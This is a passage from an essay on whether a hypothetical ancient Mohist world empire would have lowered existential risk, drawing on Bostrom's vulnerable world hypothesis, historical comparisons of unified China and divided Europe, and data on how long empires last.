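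If something like this happens, our history will eventually have a world system too, and the empire's advantage is that it would have had one before dangerous weapons appeared. That earlier start could still matter a great deal. If the century after 1945 carries an existential risk of 0.2% a year and rivalry accounts for half of it, an authority that ended rivalry from the start would lower the century's total risk from about 18% to about 9.5%. An authority established in 2200 would be too late to reduce it.

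### Inventions that a divided world might not survive

Some dangers could remain even if no state wanted to race. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it.

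He illustrates this by imagining that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but nobody knew this when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If bombs had turned out to be easy to make, hundreds of people with different motives might each have destroyed a city without needing to coordinate.

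According to the hypothesis, continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless humanity leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states can't reliably stop every individual or small group from committing a serious crime, and the world can't reliably solve its most important coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim that it is true.

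Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than 50% in world output lasting over a decade. This is far less than an existential catastrophe. Protection against black balls could therefore save billions of lives but lower existential risk much less than it lowers the risk of devastation.

Bostrom describes four kinds of vulnerability:

- In "easy nukes", individuals or small groups gain the power of mass destruction. A disease that five semi-skilled people could make in a year, and that could kill billions, would be an even worse example.
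- In "safe first strike", powerful states have strong incentives to use a terrible weapon. Nuclear submarines helped to stabilise the Cold War because an attacker couldn't expect to destroy them all. If they had been easy to track, each side might have attacked out of fear that the other was about to.
- In "worse global warming", millions of people each do a little damage that adds up to a disaster. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions would warm the world by 15 or 20 degrees.
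- In "surprising strangelets", careful people cause a disaster by accident. For example, a physics experiment might unexpectedly turn ordinary matter into a strange form that destroys the planet.

A world government would help most with the safe first strike. It could order every region to dismantle its nuclear weapons, send inspectors anywhere, and perhaps keep an arsenal in case someone secretly rebuilt theirs. It could also tax or ban the emissions. But it might not help at all with the accident, because Bostrom stipulates that people would have gone ahead even with perfect coordination.

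The early nuclear programme shows how a race can add to the risk of an accident. Physicists correctly calculated that the first atomic test wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. But in 1954 American scientists predicted that a hydrogen bomb would release the energy of 6 million tons of TNT, and it released the energy of 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium wouldn't contribute. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the wartime scientists had found a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere and had needed ten more years to be sure. They would have wanted to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. A world empire's scientists could have taken the ten years because they would have had no rival to fear.

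### How closely the empire would have to watch

In principle, humanity could also avoid a black ball by giving up invention or by changing people's motives. Bostrom thinks stopping all invention would be close to impossible, and so damaging that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. He is more hopeful about delaying particularly dangerous technologies and developing protective ones first.

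Changing motives could help if only a few states had the weapon, because making even one of them more peaceful might prevent a war. It does much less against individuals. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk from easily made weapons by only 5% or 10%. We don't know whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, so a disaster could take anywhere from thousands of attackers to one. Halving the number of willing attackers prevents a disaster only if it brings their number below the number required. Even a very successful Mohist education would therefore leave most of this danger in place.

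Bostrom therefore turns to preventive policing, which means watching people closely enough to stop an attack before it happens. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device around the neck that continuously uploads video and sound. Software looks for suspicious behaviour and alerts an officer, who can speak to the wearer or send the police. If the system cost 140 dollars per person per year, it would take less than 1% of world output.

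The police would have to be extraordinarily reliable. If one person in a million would use the weapon, a world of eight billion people contains 8,000 potential attackers. Suppose each makes one attempt and a single success would cause a disaster. If the police have a 99.9% chance of stopping each attempt, about eight attempts succeed. To have a 90% chance of stopping them all, the police can have no more than about a one in 76,000 chance of missing each attempt.

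Some states might refuse to watch their citizens this closely, for instance because their constitutions protect privacy. A single refusal could endanger everyone if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions. Preventing such an attack would therefore require close surveillance and an authority that could impose it everywhere. Bostrom says that, for this purpose, a superpower strong enough to impose the rules on the rest of the world in an emergency would be enough. The Mohist empire would be such a superpower if it actually governed the whole world.

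A world government would also already exist when a danger appeared. Countries can take decades to negotiate an agreement and build the institutions to enforce it, and Bostrom thinks that a black ball might leave them only days. Nuclear disarmament has been slow. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and still has about 12,000, although everyone has known about the danger for decades. The reduction shows that rivals can disarm to some extent without a world government, but most of it came after the Cold War had ended.

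The proposer imagined that people in the empire would accept violations of privacy for the greater good. That would remove a political obstacle to preventive policing, but the empire would still need the technology to do it. In the fourth century BC, Qin organised households into groups of five and ten and punished people who failed to report their neighbours' crimes. Such a system might discover a secret cannon foundry, but it would be much less likely to discover one person altering a virus in a laboratory where everyone worked with viruses.

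The empire could control nuclear weapons without watching everyone, because uranium mines and enrichment plants are large and hard to hide. Inspectors with the right to enter any building would be enough for most purposes. The public's willingness to accept surveillance would therefore matter mainly for weapons that a few people could make, such as engineered diseases, and it would provide little protection unless cheap cameras and computers arrived before those weapons did.

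### The liberal reply

Bostrom presents the danger of black balls as one reason for surveillance and global governance, to be weighed against their well-known drawbacks. Even if only existential risk matters, defenders of political liberty can object that a free and inventive world is better at finding protection, and that a world surveillance state is itself a serious danger.

Suppose Bostrom's urn of possible inventions contains only two balls, a deadly technology and its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, there is an even chance that the deadly one comes first. If they draw both at once, they get the antidote along with the deadly technology. More generally, a world in which many people freely pursue different ideas may be more likely to have a vaccine ready when someone makes a new disease. Officials who ban a line of research because it looks dangerous may also ban the research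 that would have led to the vaccine.

This is a good argument against clumsy bans, but an antidote protects people only if it reaches them in time. An attacker might have to release a disease only once, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people. Some weapons may also have no affordable antidote. Liberals have a stronger case when they doubt that officials can predict which discoveries will prove deadly, because nobody in the early days of quantum mechanics could have known that it would help to produce nuclear weapons.

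A world government might not use its power to prevent harm. Many governments could stop subsidising wasteful farming or fossil fuels but don't, because the people who receive the subsidies care much more about them than the taxpayers who each lose a little. A world government could spread the cost of a bad policy over even more people. Bostrom says that with effective global governance the solution to the safe first strike is trivial, since the authority can forbid the weapon. But effective governance would take more than the power to forbid a weapon, because an authority with that power may still keep the weapon for use against rebels, and may prefer weapons that nobody else understands.

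The same incentives could make the empire suppress harmless inventions. Merchants and industrialists who become rich from a new technology may demand a share of power, so officials who want to keep their positions have a reason to call the technology dangerous. The Mohist bureaucracies' willingness to delay inventions would be useful only if they delayed the right ones. The liberal reply shows that we can't estimate how many problems a world government would solve by counting the ones it could solve. But competing states also subsidise harmful industries and build terrible weapons, and the reply doesn't show that a world government would choose worse than they do.

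The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom on his own blog, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, germs or computers. He also worries about basing policy on extreme and very unlikely cases, much as lawyers say that hard cases make bad law.

Hanson is right to ask for data, and a world government would require large sacrifices to guard against an imaginary weapon. But we can learn from past attacks only about technologies that people have already invented. In 1933, nobody could have learned from a steady record of bombings whether nuclear weapons would be easy to make. The absence of a trend should make us less confident that easily made weapons are coming, but we can't use it to predict what would happen if they did.

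### Competition and what people value

Competition may also slowly change what people care about. In his essay on singletons, Bostrom points out that evolution has no general tendency to produce good outcomes. Traits that help their bearers survive and reproduce spread even if they make life worse. In the worst case, competition could lead to a world with little of value, even though nobody wanted it. This would be an existential catastrophe if people couldn't reverse it.

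The Warring States faced this pressure. In the fourth century BC, Qin's reformers gave soldiers ranks for cutting off enemy heads, and discouraged trade and scholarship because they wanted their subjects to farm and fight. Other states may have been more pleasant to live in, but Qin conquered them. A neighbour that wanted to survive had to become more like Qin, whatever its people thought of Qin's values.

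A singleton could change which traits are an advantage. Bostrom describes this as deliberately reshaping the "fitness function", the rule that determines which kinds of people, groups or machines leave the most successors. If ruthless companies kept driving out decent ones, a world government could tax or ban the methods that made ruthlessness profitable, and no company could escape by moving abroad. Bostrom mentions a similar problem in space, where Hanson has modelled a race to colonise the universe in which the fastest settlers use up resources that everyone might have shared. A singleton could prevent the race by setting limits before anyone left.

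Competing states can correct some of these pressures by treaty, but a state that gives up a profitable or warlike practice may lose ground to one that doesn't. A unified world would have no such rival, an advantage that even friendly states would find hard to match. But its officials would have to want to use that advantage well, and they would still compete with each other. If ambitious and dishonest officials won most of the promotions, the empire would gradually select for those traits.

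The Mohists would face this problem earlier, during the conquest. Although they opposed aggressive war, they would have to defeat every other state in turn. At each stage, the commanders most willing to attack would win the most territory and probably the most influence. Competition might therefore change the rulers' values before the empire was strong enough to protect people's values from it.

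## What is lost when there is only one government

A single world government has no neighbours who could rescue its people or replace it if it failed. Bostrom lists five things that limit the damage in a divided world when one state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system. Other states may overtake it, or they may invade or intervene. Some of its people may emigrate. It may adopt inventions made abroad, and its reformers or revolutionaries may copy more successful societies. None of this could happen in a bad singleton, so if its government failed, the whole civilisation would fail too.

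### How neighbours correct a failing state

Recent history has examples of most of these corrections. Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward, an attempt to industrialise China rapidly, led to a famine around 1960 that killed at least 15 million people. In late 1978 Deng Xiaoping visited Japan and Singapore, which had become much richer than China, and soon afterwards began to admit private business and foreign technology. That winter a Vietnamese army drove from power the Khmer Rouge, who had killed at least 1.5 million people in Cambodia in under four years. East Germany lost so many citizens to the West that it built a wall across Berlin in 1961. When Hungary opened its border in 1989, a new exodus helped bring down the East German government.

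These corrections are slow and unreliable. Vietnam invaded Cambodia mainly because Cambodia had been attacking its territory, and it might have left alone a tyranny that didn't attack its neighbours. North Korea hasn't reformed despite having a far richer neighbour, and its nuclear weapons discourage anyone from intervening. When states race to overtake each other, careful governments can be removed as well as stagnant ones.

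### Five states and one

Suppose that in a given century each of five states independently has a 10% chance of making a ruinous error, one it can't undo by itself. If one error anywhere destroys everyone, humanity survives only if all five avoid it, so the risk is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If humanity is lost only when all five err, the risk is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. A single world state equally prone to error would face a 10% risk in both cases. Unifying the world would cut the risk to about a quarter in the first case and multiply it by 10,000 in the second.

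Most dangers probably fall in between, and real states aren't fully independent. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that all states follow the same policy one time in five, in which case either all of them err or none do.

| Errors needed for a catastrophe | Five independent states | Five states that sometimes act alike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 35% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 8.5% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 2.7% |
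| 5 | 0.001% | 2.0% |

One state is safer than five only in the first row, assuming a world government is as likely to err as any other. If having no rivals to race halved its chance of error to 5%, one state would also be safer in the second row, but it would still be more dangerous than five in the third and fourth.

Correlation between the states lowers the risk slightly when a single state's error is enough to cause a catastrophe. But when all five must err, it makes a catastrophe about 2,000 times as likely. If the states always acted alike, the risk would be 10% in every row, and a divided world would offer no more protection than the empire.

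The first row covers inventions that can kill everyone from a single place, such as a physics experiment that destroys the planet. Nuclear war comes close, because one government's mistake can start it, but the war would also have to be bad enough to prevent any recovery. The last row covers slower failures, such as the loss of scientific knowledge, a stifling orthodoxy or ruinous farming methods. If one society avoids the error, it can preserve what the others have lost. A permanent tyranny also belongs in this row, as long as no tyrant can conquer everyone else.

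An engineered disease combines both cases, because a single laboratory can release it, but it reaches everyone only if every society fails to keep it out. Suppose each of the five states has a 10% chance of releasing such a disease, and each of the others then has an even chance of closing its borders in time. The chance that the disease reaches all five is 0.55⁵ − 0.45⁵, or about 3%. Under a world government with a 10% chance of a release and an even chance of sealing off some region in time, the chance that it reaches everyone is 5%. The divided world is more likely to have an outbreak but less likely to lose everyone. That advantage disappears if the disease spreads undetected for months, because it would infect all five states before any of them knew to close its borders.

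States' errors can become correlated. Governments copy each other's bad ideas as well as their good ones, and their scientists read the same journals and may share the same false assumption. Trade can also carry a disaster from one state to the next. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the middle of the fourteenth century, and having many governments did little to stop it.

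The corrections on Bostrom's list matter even more over longer periods. Over ten centuries, a single state has a 65% chance of making at least one ruinous error. If a catastrophe requires every state to fail, five independent states that never helped or replaced each other would have about a 12% chance of one. But if the survivors restore each failed state before the next century begins, all five must fail in the same century, and the risk over the thousand years is only 0.01%. So the safety of a divided world comes mostly from the repairs between disasters, and much less from the number of states.

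### Collapses in China and Europe

Over the past two thousand years, one large state has usually ruled China, while Europe has usually been divided into many. Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018) compare the two in *Unified China and Divided Europe*. Between AD 0 and 1800, a single authority ruled the land from the Mongolian steppe to the South China Sea for 1,008 years. Europe had 37 states in the year 600 and 114 in 1300.

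Unity had advantages. In 1750 the Chinese state collected about 12 grams of silver per person in tax. The European average was 58 grams, partly because states there had to arm themselves against each other. Ko and colleagues argue that low taxes let China's population grow faster in peacetime. But China's collapses were much worse. It had five wars before 1750 that killed more than five million people, while Europe had two. By one estimate they cite, China lost about 30 million people, a third of its population, between 1223 and 1292, and the fall of the next dynasty may have killed up to a quarter of those who were left. Europe's only comparable continent-wide collapse after the fall of Rome was the Black Death.

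One argument is that a unified empire arranges its defences around its greatest threat. For most of China's history, the capital stood near the northern frontier, although most of the people and wealth were further south. Europe's states guarded different parts of the continent, so when one of them fell, the others often still had armies and tax collectors.

Ko and colleagues warn that all such death tolls are highly speculative. Nomads from the steppe also took part in most of these Chinese wars, and a true world empire would have no foreign nomads to fear. But it could still collapse from within. An Lushan, whose eighth-century rebellion was among the deadliest, was a general in the Chinese empire's own army.

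None of these collapses came close to an existential catastrophe, since China recovered from each. They suggest that unity can make ordinary centuries better and the worst ones much worse. Someone who cares about average prosperity might accept that trade-off, but existential risk depends mainly on the worst centuries.

### Whether a unified empire would keep inventing

Rome ruled more than 80% of Europe's people, but after it fell, no European power ever controlled more than about 20%. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel considers this lasting absence of empire the most important precondition of modern economic growth and the industrial revolution. In an interview about the book, *The absence of the Roman Empire fueled Western civilization, Stanford scholar says* (Stanford News, 2019), he concedes that imperial monopolies brought peace and stability, and that division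 gave Europe some 1,500 years full of conflict. But he thinks empires tended to stifle experiment and dissent to preserve the status quo.

One of Scheidel's examples is the huge fleets that China's Ming dynasty sent across the Indian Ocean in the early fifteenth century. Koyama (2021), in *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, a review of Scheidel's book, quotes his description of them as "a textbook case of monopolistic decision making". The court spent enormous sums on the voyages and ended them when its preferences changed, and no other Chinese ruler could continue them. Columbus, by contrast, could go to Spain after he failed to persuade the king of Portugal to finance his voyage.

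Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, describes the same advantage for thinkers in a column for VoxEU. Publishers in Protestant cities printed the Galileo books that the Church had banned in Italy. Spinoza's publisher in Amsterdam put "Hamburg" on a title page to mislead the censors. In *Mobility, Creativity, and Technological Development*, Mokyr (2005) also retells a Roman story about a man who offered the emperor Tiberius unbreakable glass. Tiberius made sure nobody else knew the secret and then had the man executed, because he feared for the profits of his own glassworks.

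This suggests that Europe's rulers didn't have to be especially fond of new ideas. In a passage quoted by the Schumacher Center for a New Economics, Scheidel says the state system helped mainly by preventing conservative forces from coordinating to suppress innovation, and less by driving people to compete. If each of five states independently has a 30% chance of tolerating a new idea, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, compared with 30% under a single government.

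Europe's other peculiarities may have caused both its division and the inventions. In *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (2023), Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues tested whether geography alone could have kept Europe divided. They split the world into hexagonal cells and simulated wars and secessions between 1000 BC and AD 1500. In the model, war is more common in fertile cells, and mountains, seas and extreme temperatures make conquest harder. They measured a region's unity by squaring each state's share of its cells and adding the results, so a region under one ruler scores 1 and a region with five equal states scores 0.2. After 2,500 simulated years, China scored close to 1 and Europe still scored about 0.2.

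China and Europe unified at a similar pace only when the model left out both obstacles and differences in land fertility. This makes it less likely that Europe stayed divided because its people were already unusually inventive. The model doesn't test whether division made them inventive, and the coastlines that kept conquerors out may also have encouraged trade and shipbuilding.

There are other reasons for doubt. Mokyr himself notes that India, the Middle East and Africa were divided for much of their history and had no industrial revolution. He thinks Europe also needed its common culture. Scholars all over the continent read Latin, so an author in a small state could write for a large audience. In Reason, a reviewer of Scheidel's book asks why the breakthrough took so long if division was the key. Western Europe had been divided for well over a thousand years by then, and many parts of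 it had been behind the most advanced Asian societies for centuries. Koyama is sympathetic to Scheidel, but admits that nobody yet knows "how much it mattered". Sustained industrial growth has begun independently only once, so it's hard to separate the effect of division from the effects of everything else special about Europe.

### The advantages of size

The economist Michael Kremer made a contrary argument in 1993. A large population whose members are in contact should progress faster than a small one, because more people have more ideas and one person's use of an idea doesn't stop others from using it. Kremer supported this with a natural experiment. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from Eurasia and Africa, and from each other. By 1500 the places with the most people had the most advanced technology. The Tasmanians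 had some of the simplest tools on record, and the people of Flinders Island had died out.

A Mohist empire that joined the Americas to Eurasia a thousand years early would bring many more people into contact. It could also spread a common written language and build roads without customs posts. But Kremer's largest region, which was also the most inventive, always contained many states. His evidence supports the value of contact between people, which independent states can also have if they trade and share books. Ko and colleagues mention a growth model by Nils-Petter Lagerlöf in which unity gives inventors the benefits of scale, while division gives states a stronger incentive to innovate.

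China under the Song dynasty (960–1279) is the best example of an inventive empire. It had printed books, paper money, gunpowder weapons and the magnetic compass before Europe did. Ko and colleagues point out that China, which was usually united, was the most economically developed region for much of history. Koyama calls the Song boom an "efflorescence", a period of growth from trade and cities that doesn't lead to continuous invention. But no state had achieved continuous invention by then, so the comparison with later Europe is a little unfair.

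The Song also had serious rivals, such as the Jin, and much of its work on gunpowder was for wars against them, so its record can support either side. Koyama reports a similar point from Andrade, that China was often divided and at war before 1683. Andrade therefore doubts that competition explains the earlier differences between Chinese and European weapons, although he agrees that it drives military innovation.

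The Mohists' own history suggests a problem with the plan. Mohism and its rival schools developed when teachers could travel from court to court looking for a ruler who would listen. Qin united China in 221 BC, leaving only one court, and ordered the burning of many books eight years later. The Mohists disappeared as an organised school around this time, though it isn't clear how far unification was responsible.

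A world empire would probably invent less than a group of medium-sized states that traded and exchanged books. It might still invent more than many tiny states with little contact. We can't determine from the evidence how large either difference would be.

### What stagnation would do to the risk

If Scheidel is right, the critic in the original discussion may have been wrong to expect much faster progress under the Mohists. The traveller's designs would advance technology only once, and the empire might then slow further progress for centuries.

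A long halt in technological progress at the level of gunpowder and sailing ships would add very little risk. But if the empire stalled after building nuclear weapons, and the risk of catastrophe was 0.2% a year, five hundred extra years would carry a 63% chance of catastrophe. A permanent halt at either level would be an existential catastrophe.

Stagnation would delay protective inventions as well as dangerous ones. Political division helped Galileo find a publisher, but it would also help a weapon designer find a patron. Suppose each state decides separately whether to allow each line of research, and a disaster happens if someone develops a certain weapon and nobody develops the defence against it. The risk of disaster then depends on how permissive the states are.

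| Chance that a state allows each line of research | Risk with five states | Risk with one state |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 9% |
| 30% | 14% | 21% |

If states rarely grant permission, having more of them mostly makes the weapon more likely. If they often grant it, somebody will probably build the weapon, and the main benefit of having more states is that somebody will probably develop the defence too. An empire could therefore be safer than five states if all are cautious, but more dangerous if all are permissive. These figures assume that a defence developed in one state reaches all the others, which rivals might not allow.

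Having no foreign enemies, the empire might slow weapons research more than other research, and so do better than this. But its officials might be particularly hostile to research that made their own policies look dangerous. In 1983 scientists in both the United States and the Soviet Union published calculations of a nuclear winter. Neither government could have kept the idea from the world by silencing its own scientists, but a world empire that relied on nuclear weapons to deter its provinces from rebelling could have suppressed it everywhere.

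### Whether the empire could preserve diversity

Bostrom points out that a singleton could contain many groups with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and that a good one might deliberately maintain a variety of societies and regions to reduce the danger of a single mistake. Several corrections from his list could then work between provinces. People could leave a badly run province, methods could spread from a good one, and the central government could intervene where a local ruler had failed. There would still be nobody outside the central government who could correct it.

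China's reforms after 1978 show that a large unified state can run experiments of this kind. In 1980 the government opened four special economic zones to foreign investors, including Shenzhen, and later extended similar policies to other cities. But Shenzhen lies just across the border from Hong Kong, which was then a British colony. Officials could see that a different system had made people in the same region much richer. The rulers of a world empire would have no outside example to show them what their own experiments had missed.

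A government that had conquered the world would have strong reasons not to maintain this variety. Koyama explains that rebuilding an empire in medieval Europe would have meant destroying local nobilities, crushing independent cities and subordinating the Church. These institutions gave Europeans somewhere else to turn. Scheidel expects that a surviving Roman empire would have resembled the Byzantine one, which regulated the economy, managed its church and never adopted parliaments or self-governing towns. After Qin conquered its rivals, it imposed one script, one currency and one set of weights and measures on all of China. The Mohists taught that people should adopt their superiors' judgements of right and wrong, so they might have seen a province with its own ideas as a problem.

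A province independent enough to correct the others could also secede. The empire could allow local laws and customs with little risk, but a province able to check the capital would need its own income and probably its own soldiers. Few conquerors would accept that in a territory they had just spent a generation subduing.

In the early centuries, distance would preserve some variety whatever the government wanted. Officials who needed months to reach a province could collect taxes there, but they couldn't closely supervise its schools and workshops. Railways and the telegraph would remove much of this protection. In our history they arrived about a century before nuclear weapons, so the empire would become more uniform shortly before the period when a lack of variety is most dangerous.

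Even a government that wanted diversity would have to limit it. If every province could run its own smallpox laboratory, the empire would again have many places where one error could kill everyone. It would need to impose strict common rules on such laboratories while leaving provinces free in matters such as taxes, farming and philosophy, where one province's success could make up for the others' failures. Its officials might well prefer to control those matters and be lax about laboratories, since a laboratory with loyal staff would threaten their positions less than a visibly better governed province.

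## How long the empire would last

If the empire broke up before nuclear weapons were invented, it could not protect anyone from them, and if it broke up later, its rival generals would inherit them. It could also last too long, as a tyranny that nobody could ever remove. There is much more historical evidence about break-up, because many empires have ended and no tyranny has yet proved permanent.

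### The lifespans of past empires

Arbesman (2011) studied 41 empires that existed between 3000 BC and AD 600. They lasted about 220 years on average, and their lifespans roughly followed an exponential distribution, so an empire that had ruled for 200 years was about as likely to fall in the next year as one that had ruled for 20. Under this distribution, the chance of lasting at least t years is e^(−t/L), where L is the average lifespan.

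How long the Mohists would have to last depends on how much technology the traveller brought. About 185 years passed between the start of the industrial revolution, around 1760, and the first nuclear weapons. If the empire began with an early industrial economy, as the critic thought it would have to, and then developed at our pace, its chance of still existing when nuclear weapons arrived would be e^(−185/220), or about 43%. Its chance of still existing two centuries after that would be about 17%.

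Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the analysis with 168 empires from the last five thousand years. He also found that lifespans followed an exponential distribution, but with an average of 298 years, which improves the Mohists' chances somewhat.

| Years the empire has to last | Chance if the average is 220 years | Chance if the average is 298 years |
|---|---|---|
| 185 | 43% | 54% |
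| 385 | 17% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| 2,345 | 0.002% | 0.04% |

The last row is the time from 400 BC to 1945. That length of time is a serious problem for the cautious version of the plan, in which the traveller brings little more than gunpowder so that dangerous inventions don't arrive too early. A slow start gives institutions more time to mature, but on these figures the empire would almost certainly be gone before those inventions arrived.

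The exponential formula may underestimate how often states last a very long time. Ciliberti's list includes two that lasted around 2,000 years, the Pandyan dynasty in south India and Elam in Iran, while the formula predicts only about 0.2 such cases among 168. But the evidence for them is thin. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, Kemp (2024) left Elam and 29 other cases out of his list of more than 440 states because their dates or status as states seemed too uncertain. Both states were also regional powers, so they are weak evidence of how long anyone could hold the whole world.

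### What counts as the end

Kemp warns that the end of a state in his data can be a full collapse of its institutions, a change of political form such as Rome's move from republic to empire, or the replacement of one dynasty by another. Ciliberti counts every Chinese dynasty separately but treats the Roman and Byzantine empires as one state. These choices greatly affect the average lifespans. If a general murdered the Mohist emperor and took the throne, a historian might record the end of one empire and the start of another, but a single government would still control all the world's weapons.

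The figures therefore overstate the danger of break-up, but they may understate the danger that the empire stops being useful, because the murderer might keep the weapons and not care about the far future.

China also reunited after most of its collapses. A single authority ruled it for 1,008 of the 1,800 years that Ko and colleagues examined, so an empire that followed the same pattern would be united a little more than half the time. But Chinese dynasties usually reunited the country by war, and such a war between nuclear-armed provinces would be as dangerous as the rivalries the empire was supposed to end.

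### Whether states weaken with age

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, found that a state's risk of ending depends on its age, contrary to Arbesman. They applied survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the risk of death, to hundreds of premodern states. The risk rose steeply over roughly the first two centuries and then levelled off. A person's risk of dying, by contrast, doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, so almost nobody lives much beyond 100. A few states last far longer than average because their risk stops rising.

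Scheffer and colleagues suggest that states might weaken for reasons including environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality, and institutions through which a small group extracts wealth from everyone else, but they haven't shown which of these is responsible. One sign of weakening is slower recovery from shocks. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) describes their example of the Pueblo farmers in what is now the south-western United States, who recovered more slowly from each of their crises around AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285. According to Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), Scheffer considers the evidence strong but not irrefutable, since suitable data don't exist for most premodern states.

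If an empire became more likely to fall as it aged, it would have a better chance of surviving for a short period but a worse chance of surviving for a long one. Suppose the yearly risk of falling climbs steadily from zero to 0.7% over 200 years and then stays there, giving an average lifespan of about 230 years. The chance of lasting 185 years is then about 55%, compared with 45% for an empire with a constant yearly risk and the same average lifespan. But the chance of lasting 385 years is only 14%, compared with 19%. The Mohists would be more likely to reach nuclear weapons if their empire aged, but their government would be old and fragile by then.

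Some states are unstable from the start. *Cliophysics*, a study of political instability in Africa, describes countries where the risk of regime change was high at first, then constant, and then rose again. An empire that had just conquered the world would have hundreds of millions of subjects who remembered their independence, so its first decades might also be high-risk.

### Why the old data may mislead

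Unlike all these states, a world empire would have no neighbours. Ciliberti thinks competition may explain why old empires are no safer than young ones. An empire keeps improving, but its rivals do too, so it becomes no more secure. Without rivals, a world empire might become more secure as it gained experience.

*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states in the Old World* presents a computer model of farming societies in which 30% of states collapse from within and growing neighbours annex the rest. If we assume that a world empire, having no rivals, would face only the internal 30% of the yearly risk of ending, its average lifespan rises from 220 years to about 730, and its chance of lasting 185 years rises from 43% to 78%.

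That estimate is too hopeful, because a state that escapes annexation can still collapse later. In the model, the very large states don't last as long as their size would suggest, and all the largest ones collapse from within. This happens because the number of people who expect wealth and high office grows with the population, until the state can't satisfy them and they turn against it. States that begin with a small population take about 500 years to reach this point, while their successors, which begin with more people, last only about 200.

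An industrial economy might escape this cycle by creating new positions in business, science and engineering as fast as people want them. Railways and the telegraph would also help the government hear of a rebellion and send troops before it spread. Scheffer accepts that modern technology and economic cooperation may be stabilising, but he told the University of Exeter that we can't expect modern societies to be immune to the old mechanisms. Inequality, for instance, could grow in a factory economy as easily as in a farming one.

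There has never been a world government, so no dataset can settle how long one would last. Taagepera, in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, found that the number of separate states has fallen over five thousand years on a trend that would reach one only around the year 4000. The Mohists would be trying to unite the world more than four thousand years before that, with worse communications than anyone will have then.

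### Civil war in a world state

A world government could still face civil war, even with no foreign states left to fight. A commenter on *Singleton*, an online essay about the risks and benefits of world government, objects that conflicts between states would probably become conflicts between groups inside one state. People already fight wars of secession and revolution, and a world government, with a more diverse population than any existing state, would have no obvious way to avoid them.

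Ending war between states would not end most wars, because most wars in recent decades have been civil wars. The political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin counted 127 civil wars between 1945 and 1999, which killed at least 16 million people. The 25 wars between states in the same period killed about 3 million.

A world empire would be created by military conquest, so it might not be as stable as today's rich democracies, where rival parties are usually less dangerous than rival nations and well-designed political systems make revolutions uncommon. Great powers now own nearly all nuclear weapons, so even a few wars between them could matter more for existential risk than a hundred civil wars fought with rifles. In a world empire, though, those nuclear weapons would be inside the state that was having the civil war.

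The Taiping war shows how large a civil war can become. Its leader, Hong Xiuquan, had repeatedly failed China's civil service examinations and came to believe he was the younger brother of Jesus. His followers rebelled around 1850, took Nanjing in 1853 and held it until the Qing dynasty defeated them in 1864. The war was confined to China and fought mainly with spears, muskets and cannon, yet it killed perhaps 20 to 30 million people, mostly through hunger and disease. That was about 2% of the world's population. The same share of today's eight billion people would be 130 to 200 million.

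With modern weapons, much would depend on who held them when the fighting began. If the emperor stationed missiles in the provinces, a rebel governor could seize them. If he kept them all near the capital, the leaders of a successful coup there would control the whole arsenal. Rebels and loyalists would both have a reason not to destroy the territory they were fighting over, since each side would want to rule it. But deterrence also depends on leaders having something to lose, and a leader who is losing a civil war often expects to die anyway. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* cites a count in which 43 of 69 Roman emperors died violently.

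Engineered diseases would be worse than nuclear weapons in this respect, because a general can choose the target of a nuclear strike but can't keep a disease away from his own side. A desperate faction might release one anyway, or lose control of a laboratory during the fighting.

### How often the throne changes hands

The most dangerous moments would come when a ruler died or lost power. Haywood's *Here today, gone tomorrow?* studied the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BC to 1911. A reign was equally likely to end in any year, however long the emperor had ruled, and half ended within ten years. This implies an average reign of about 14 years, or roughly seven successions in a century.

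If each succession has a 2% chance of starting a civil war, and each such war in the nuclear age has a 5% chance of ending in existential catastrophe, seven successions carry a risk of about 0.7%. If one succession in five leads to a civil war, the risk over the same century rises to about 7%. That would cancel most of the improvement in the earlier example, where ending rivalry lowered the century's risk from about 18% to 9.5%. All these rates are invented, but they show that the empire's advantage depends heavily on how it chooses its rulers.

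A nuclear empire can fall apart without anyone using its nuclear weapons, as the Soviet Union did in 1991. It left thousands of warheads in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. In August of that year, before the breakup, officials attempting a coup had cut off its president, Mikhail Gorbachev, from the controls of the arsenal for several days. By the end of 1996 all the warheads had gone to Russia. But the Soviet successor states had outside help, which a collapsing world empire would not have. The United States helped to pay for moving and dismantling the weapons, and together with Britain it joined Russia in giving the other three states security assurances.

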